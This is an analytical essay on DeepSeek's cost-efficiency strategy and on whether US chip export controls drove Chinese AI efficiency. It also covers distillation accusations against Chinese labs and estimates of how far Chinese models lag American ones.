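DeepSeek's low prices started a price war in 2024, and many people took them as a sign that it was looking for an alternative to scale. Liang told investors that cutting costs is compatible with scaling, because the lower the cost, the larger the model DeepSeek can train and afford to run on the same chips.

A lab that doubles the useful work it gets from each chip can double a model's active parameters and train it on the same text in the same time. Serving users works the same way. A rich lab can reach the larger model by adding chips instead. Liang said big companies tend to do this, whereas DeepSeek puts efficiency first.

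Liang gave other motives for efficiency besides scarcity. He said his staff are ordinary people who know what it is like to pay for AI services, and that they cheered in the company's group chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been. He also wanted the models to run on Chinese chips. He thought an ordinary commercial company had little reason to care about efficiency, because a cheaper service brings in less revenue.

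Liang said that he set DeepSeek's low prices so that new equipment would pay for itself in ten months, which he described as roughly a sixfold return. The sixfold figure is consistent with equipment that lasts five years. He thought doubling the prices would have nearly doubled revenue, because usage would barely have fallen. For the same reason, he expected further price cuts to attract few new customers.

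This last point suggests that, at DeepSeek's current prices, extra demand would use little of the compute freed by an efficiency gain, so the company could put most of that compute into bigger models. That could change if, as Liang expects, better agents allow customers to hand over more work.

### Research that needs few chips

One investor asked how DeepSeek divides its resources between improving coding agents, where the goal is fairly clear, and continual learning, where nobody knows what will work. Liang answered that the second kind of research takes hardly any resources and very few chips, but needs ideas. He compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can try, and said DeepSeek differs from other companies mainly in spending time thinking about the question.

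凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) quotes Liang as saying that "CoT" (chain of thought) takes no resources. The transcript is garbled here, and he may well have said "CL", since the question was about continual learning.

If he is right, a lab with few chips could make the next big discovery before a lab with many. But the claim covers only the earliest stage. In the 2024 interview, he said multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving design in DeepSeek's models, began with one young researcher's idea, and a team then spent months getting it to work. A lab can have an idea about continual learning without GPUs, but it would need them to test the idea in a large model.

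### Does the lag match the gap?

Near the end of the meeting, Liang said in summary that DeepSeek lagged the United States while using a twentieth of its compute. In the Chinese text, he put the lag at 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, then "simply put" two years, and finally one to two years. 凤凰网科技 chose 12 to 18 months for its summary. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was only three to six months behind, but that estimate covered reasoning and compared V4-Pro with models already on sale. Liang seems to have also had a larger, unreleased American model in mind.

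He also didn't say whom he was comparing when he gave the figure of one-twentieth. Estimates suggest a gap of about seven times between China and the United States as a whole, so he was probably comparing DeepSeek or a typical Chinese lab with a leading American one.

Suppose a lab has a twentieth of the leader's compute and has to match the leader's present model by efficiency alone. If efficiency improves g times a year, the time t in years follows from

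(1/20) × gᵗ = 1, so t = ln 20 / ln g

If efficiency triples each year, which is close to the best-known estimate of worldwide progress, the calculation gives 2.7 years. If it grows sixfold each year, nearer to some later estimates, the result is 1.7 years. The calculation assumes that the smaller lab's compute stays fixed, both labs start out equally efficient, compute accounts for the whole difference between their models, and the smaller lab's efficiency improves as fast as the world average.

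Liang's one to two years fits the faster rate and is too short for the slower one. The likeliest reason is that DeepSeek's compute isn't fixed. Suppose instead that both labs' training compute grows 4.5 times a year, about the recent trend for notable models, so that the ratio between them stays at 20. The follower then reaches the leader's present level much sooner:

| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency alone | Efficiency and growing compute |
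|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 14 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 years | 11 months |

The leader keeps advancing in the meantime, so the follower stays 11 to 14 months behind as long as the ratio holds. That lag is close to the middle of Liang's range. To maintain it, DeepSeek would only have to improve its efficiency as fast as everyone else and keep buying chips.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that Chinese labs use compute as efficiently as the leading labs. If they still needed four times the compute to achieve the same performance, as Liang estimated in 2024, the effective gap would be 80-fold, and efficiency gains alone would take 4.0 years to close it at the slower rate and 2.4 years at the faster. Chinese labs could shorten this time by copying the leader.

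Liang told the investors that falling behind gives a lab one benefit, more time to find clever methods. But he wanted to cut the lag to six months, or even three, with "a fraction" of American compute. Under the assumptions in the table's last column, a six-month lag requires between a fifth and a quarter of the leader's compute, and a three-month lag requires about half.

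## Did the chip restrictions cause the efficiency?

Liang Wenfeng told his investors that a lab that has fallen behind at least has time to look for clever methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made a much stronger claim in early 2025. She wrote, in a passage CSIS quotes, that China's efficiency achievements were "a direct response" to American export restrictions.

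If the chip restrictions caused the efficiency, Chinese labs should have begun or stepped up their work on it after October 2022. Their methods should make up for the particular weaknesses of the chips they could buy. And American labs, which had plenty of chips, should have put less effort into the same methods.

### Most of the methods are older than the controls

Most of V3's saving in chip-hours comes from its mixture-of-experts design, which originated in the West. Robert Jacobs and colleagues described the idea in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* in 1991. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google, applied it to language models with up to 137 billion parameters. By January 2021, Google had one with 1.6 trillion.

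Chinese researchers took up mixture-of-experts models in 2021. In June, a team under Tang Jie at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters. In October, Lin Junyang and colleagues at Alibaba reported in *M6-10T* that they had trained a model with 10 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs in ten days. That was far too little time to train a model of that size well, but it shows that Lin's team was already trying to get more out of a small number of chips a year before the United States restricted them.

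Training with 8-bit numbers has a similar history. Naigang Wang and colleagues at IBM trained small models this way in 2018. Nvidia announced the H100, with circuits for 8-bit training, in March 2022. That September, researchers from Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed two 8-bit formats in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* and tested them on language models with up to 175 billion parameters. DeepSeek used one of those formats to train V3.

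DeepSeek developed its most original methods, latent attention and GRPO, after the controls began, but Liang only founded the company in 2023. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot the same year, so neither lab has a record from before October 2022 for comparison. OpenAI also released ChatGPT 54 days after the first rule, which set off a rush of Chinese companies into language models, so any change in Chinese research after 2022 could be a response to either event. CSIS describes Liang's older hedge fund, High-Flyer, as obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls, although a trading firm mainly wants fast answers rather than low computing costs.

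There is no good evidence that progress sped up either. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, based on results from 2012 to 2023, most of which predate the first rule. CSIS considers DeepSeek's gains a continuation of the existing trend. Nobody seems to have published a separate trend for Chinese labs, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

### Few of the methods answer a specific chip

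The table sorts the main methods by whether they make up for a weakness of the chips Chinese labs could get. It includes Shazeer's 2019 work because he shrank the key-value cache by having attention heads share keys and values, five years before DeepSeek shrank it by compressing them.

| Method | Related Western work | Makes up for a weakness of the available chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google, 2017 | No, it increases traffic between chips |
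| 8-bit training | IBM, 2018; Nvidia, Arm and Intel, 2022 | Slightly, by halving some of the traffic |
| Latent attention | Shazeer at Google, 2019 | No |
| Muon | Keller Jordan, 2024 | No |
| Training V3 without tensor parallelism | Already a familiar option | Yes, the H800's slower NVLink |
| Adapting training software to MetaX and Ascend chips | None needed | Yes |

The controls led to the methods in the last two rows, but these mostly recovered performance that the restricted chips would otherwise have lost. The methods that save the most computation would have been just as attractive to a lab with plenty of H100s.

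Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, offer a further case: Tencent, which ran its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. They argue that software and modelling techniques let the company get by with the weaker chip. They also found Tencent using chips that the controls did restrict, so it was not relying on those techniques alone. They treat its success as an example of broader efficiency gains in machine learning, which makes it poor evidence for a specifically Chinese response to the controls.

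### Labs with plenty of chips economised too

Meta is the best example of an American lab that passed up a large saving in compute. Its 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that the company chose an ordinary design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. Meta used 16,384 H100s, enough to train a model that needed ten times as many operations per token as V3. DeepSeek had 2,048 H800s, too few to make such a model practical.

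Other American labs did economise. Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used a mixture-of-experts architecture. Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, said in November 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic, a year before DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $0.60 for the somewhat weaker GPT-4o mini in July 2024. In Xiao and colleagues' price comparison, the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 was Google's.

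In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, or 4.4%, compared with 5.5% for V3. OpenAI reported that training took about 2.1 million H100-hours, three-quarters of V3's total in H800-hours. DeepSeek had explained its methods by then, and OpenAI may have learned from them, but no chip shortage forced OpenAI to adopt such a sparse design.

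Labs with plenty of chips didn't consistently do less to improve efficiency, but scarcity probably did affect how much trouble a lab would take over it. Meta had enough chips to avoid the instability of a sparse model by training a dense one, while DeepSeek had to write its own scheduling software and work around the addition errors in Nvidia's 8-bit circuits. This supports the claim that the controls made efficiency a higher priority in China, but that claim is much weaker than Zhang's.

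### Prices, money and habit

Chinese labs also had commercial reasons to economise. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 large language models in the Chinese market and thinks the industry may lose money until 2030, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek and Tencent don't charge for their chatbots. A company that earns little or nothing from each answer has to keep the cost of answering low, however many chips it owns. This pressure explains savings in inference, such as Moonshot halving the number of attention heads in K2, better than it explains savings in training.

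Lack of money is clearly the better explanation for 01.AI, which could rent chips and still gave up on large models. It is less clear for the big companies. CSIS says that before the controls, the leading Chinese firms spent nearly as much on data centres as American ones. If so, the controls caused some of the later gap in spending, since a company can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. Money also became easier to raise. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and that Zhipu planned to put the proceeds of a share listing into its pursuit of AGI.

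Research skill also matters, and Chinese AI research was improving before 2022. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) finds that the average Chinese AI paper has had more citations than the average American one since about 2019. This doesn't prove that Chinese papers were better, because citations depend partly on how many researchers in the same country can cite a paper. But it does suggest that China would have had strong AI labs in 2024 even without the export rules.

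### Distillation from American models

American companies say some Chinese labs got part of their models' ability by training on the outputs of American models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the New York Times that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, because DeepSeek's early models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. That seems too confident, because the web was full of ChatGPT's output by 2024 and DeepSeek's V3 model could have picked it up from ordinary web pages.

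The later accusations are more specific. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) adds that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot. In July, Moonshot had denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credited original changes to the architecture. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

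Outsiders can't check Anthropic's count, and both American companies compete with the labs they accuse. The best independent support for their accusations comes from people on the Chinese side. One person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which implies that Zhipu depended on distilled data.

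If that count is right, 200 million exchanges would be a large amount of data for post-training but a small amount for pre-training. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models, so the exchanges would be 250 times as many, though spread over several companies. At a thousand tokens each, they would total 200 billion tokens, a little over 1% of what V3 trained on. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, similarly told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, while limits on remote computing would hit the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

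Post-training has become a much bigger part of building a model. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that it took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Distillation may therefore explain more of the performance of Chinese models in 2026 than in 2024. It can't explain why V3 needed so few operations per token, because that depends on the model's design, not on the text it was trained on.

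### Chips that the controls did not stop

The labs also had capable Nvidia chips despite the controls. CSIS reports that there was almost no demand for smuggled chips while Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 in China, because the legal chips were good enough. High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100s before the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and Moonshot trained K2 on them.

Large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, after the rules had tightened. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that chip smuggling is hard to stop because factories make chips by the million and people can hide them in luggage-sized loads. Chipmaking machines are easier to control because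 they are heavy, few in number and useless without expert maintenance.

Renting mattered most to Moonshot, which rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres full of Nvidia chips. A Chinese lab could be short of compute even while many chips inside China sat idle. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80% may have been unused, many of them in badly run centres that could not serve models reliably.

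Chinese labs still had far fewer chips than their American rivals, but they were not really cut off, so their models are poor evidence of what a lab can do when it is. Zhipu may soon provide better evidence. It had planned GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters. While that model was late, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Independent tests have not yet confirmed this. If they do, Zhipu will have found a way to get more from a smaller model while its larger one was delayed.

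### What studies of export controls have found

The best causal study is about an older rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examine American limits from 2007 on exports to China with possible military uses. The US government first proposed to control 77 categories of product and then dropped 18 of them. That let the researchers compare Chinese firms that had imported controlled products with similar firms that had imported only the dropped ones:

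effect = change at affected firms − change at comparison firms

Affected firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by about 90%. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, relative to the comparison firms. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies.

This is solid evidence that export controls can provoke innovation, but the comparison firms may have differed in other ways, because officials chose which products to drop partly by whether China could get them elsewhere. The study also measures effort and patents, which don't show whether the firms ended up better off than if they had kept their imports. Its result for suppliers is probably more relevant to Huawei than to DeepSeek.

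By contrast, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) finds that American restrictions on particular Chinese firms reduced the number and quality of those firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors. Firms that were already strong innovators lost less. The results may differ because the 2007 rule took away products, which a firm can try to replace, while the other restrictions also took away collaborators. DeepSeek mainly faces the loss of products, while Zhipu, on the trade blacklist since 2025, faces the loss of both.

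In *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, Chen reports on a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies between 2010 and 2020. The study attributes a 52.9% rise in research spending in the targeted sectors to American sanctions. It also finds that innovation became considerably more expensive, which means the firms were spending more for each result, not becoming more efficient.

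The study closest to the question is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which combined six sources of data, including policy documents, model releases and patents. The researchers used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to count how often developers copied repositories in the five weeks before and after four American policy events, including the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023. After the events, weekly copies per repository related to language models rose by 0.143 among developers the researchers associate with China and by 0.012 among those they associate with the United States, a difference of one extra copy of each repository about every eight weeks.

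The researchers guessed each developer's country from the time of day. They assigned all activity up to hour 17, three-quarters of the day, to China. If the times are in UTC, as is usual for GitHub data, that period includes the whole working day in Europe and the morning on the American east coast. The window after the last event, in December 2024, also includes the release of DeepSeek-V3, which would have attracted developers regardless of US policy.

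Jin and colleagues also counted papers on efficiency from January 2022 to December 2025, under headings such as compression, cheap fine-tuning and inference. They measured how far China's count had pulled ahead of America's since the third quarter of 2022:

(China − US, now) − (China − US, third quarter of 2022)

China's count of efficiency papers rose relative to America's, but these are raw counts, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall. If Chinese authors had started with 200 such papers and American authors with 100, and both totals had then tripled, the gap would have grown from 100 to 300 without either country becoming more interested in efficiency. Efficiency papers as a share of each country's AI papers would have been a more informative measure. The study would also have been more informative with more than three calendar quarters of data from before the controls. Jin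 and colleagues describe their results only as associations.

*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, finds that AI benchmark scores rose after each phase of the restrictions. Scores also rose in every other period, so these increases alone are not evidence that the restrictions caused them. Chinese chip patents are slightly better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions* reports that Chinese filings grew by 42% between 2022–23 and 2023–24, compared with 9% for American filings. However, these figures don't measure AI efficiency. China was also already subsidising its chip industry heavily, which could explain some of the growth.

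People who defend the controls often cite CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, but it covers only chip firms from the United States and allied countries, so it doesn't show whether the controls made Chinese AI more efficient. Andreas Schumacher examined the thirty firms in a leading American index of chip stocks and used what executives told investors to sort them into affected and unaffected groups. He then compared the two years before October 2022 with the two years after. Research spending rose by 68% at the affected firms and by 27% at the others. Patent data for the period were not yet available, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing.

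The study suggests that the controls didn't stop companies such as Nvidia from investing in research. It covers no Chinese firms or AI labs. Schumacher offers the AI boom as a likely reason for the result, since the firms the controls affected were the ones selling chips for AI data centres.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Recent estimates of the gap vary a lot. Those below include DeepSeek's and Liang's own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested V4-Pro, according to Inc. Russia's *Новости* (2026). The November figures come from Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

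| Estimate by | Date | Chinese models' distance from the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on V4-Pro's reasoning | 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| NIST, on V4-Pro overall | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Liang Wenfeng | May 2026 | one to two years |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, on LiveBench scores | October 2026 | 3% |
| Mozilla | November 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

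The first two rows are about the same model. DeepSeek looked only at reasoning, which is a strength of Chinese models, while NIST combined several abilities. Liang seems to have been thinking of unreleased American models, which public tests leave out.

The size of the gap depends just as much on the choice of test. On LiveBench, a mixed set of questions and tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a gap of about 3%. On an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, Ahmed gives scores of 47 for China and 65 for the United States, a gap of 28%. The LiveBench gap is also larger when measured by points lost, since V4.1 Flash lost about 14% more than Anthropic's model. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so the 3% gap shows how close one very good model came and does not describe the Chinese industry as a whole.

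Turning a score into a time requires another step:

lag in months = points behind / points the frontier gains per month

A 3% gap and a six-month gap can both be right, because the lag in months depends on how fast the best score is rising. A deficit of 2.3 points is a lag of about one month on a test where the best score rises by two points a month, but nearly eight months where it rises by only 0.3.

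Whether the US-China AI gap is closing also depends on the measure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 6% in June. It fell to 3% after V4.1 Flash came out in September. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) had already reported a fall from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The two series probably reflect different tests and the timing of releases, since otherwise China would have nearly caught up by early 2025, fallen far behind and then caught up again.

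China's lag, measured in months, shows little sign of lasting change. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, about what it found in November. Qian says that Epoch's index shows China "nowhere close to catching up". The lag can hold steady while score gaps shrink, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. Ahmed warns that the lag could grow to nine months as the new rules on overseas computing and the measures against distillation take effect.

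### Do the controls work?

Critics of the controls make two different complaints, that they failed and that they backfired. The first has some support. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models, and a lag of about half a year is small after four years of restrictions. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* also cites research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found the controls wiped out $130 billion of American firms' market value, along with some lending, profits and jobs.

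The second complaint, that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, is harder to sustain. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* made this argument in January 2025. A lab's capability depends roughly on its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If Chinese labs would have had three times as many chips without the controls, then the controls helped them only if scarcity made them more than three times as efficient. V3's workarounds for the slow links between its chips got them to about the same share of peak speed as Meta's. That is impressive engineering, but far short of a threefold gain over an unrestricted lab. The bigger savings came from methods that American labs could also use.

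Supporters of the controls argue that China would be further along if it had been able to buy chips freely. CSIS thinks it might have overtaken the United States. It adds that Nvidia could sell every chip it had made since 2022, so each one that didn't go to China went to another customer, usually an American one. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the American lead rests solely on computing power, and that Huawei's low output shows the controls are working. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. But statements by Liang and Lin Junyang support them, since both say they could do more with more compute.

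The evidence of harm is also stronger for deployment than for training. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users after R1's success. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS doubts that explanation. AI Frontiers says Chinese companies have almost no share of the AI computing market outside China because they can't get enough chips to build data centres abroad.

The argument that the controls backfired is strongest for chipmaking. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a more urgent and unified push for self-sufficiency since 2022, as the 2007 study would predict. But the controls sped up a push that had already begun. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the goal of self-sufficiency to a 2006 government plan, and notes that the chip equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. According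 to AI Frontiers, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips if it could have bought the best chipmaking machines, whereas in July 2025 China was still a marginal producer. That could change if Huawei and its suppliers succeed, which a few years of data can't rule out.

Whether the export controls have worked depends partly on what one wanted from them. Chinese labs have still built models close to the frontier, but the controls have probably delayed larger models and limited how many users the labs can serve.

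The November 2026 rule on overseas computing will be the sharpest test yet of whether chip restrictions cause efficiency, because it takes away chips that labs were already using. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. According to a person who spoke to Reuters, it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which could delay Kimi K4 to mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs.
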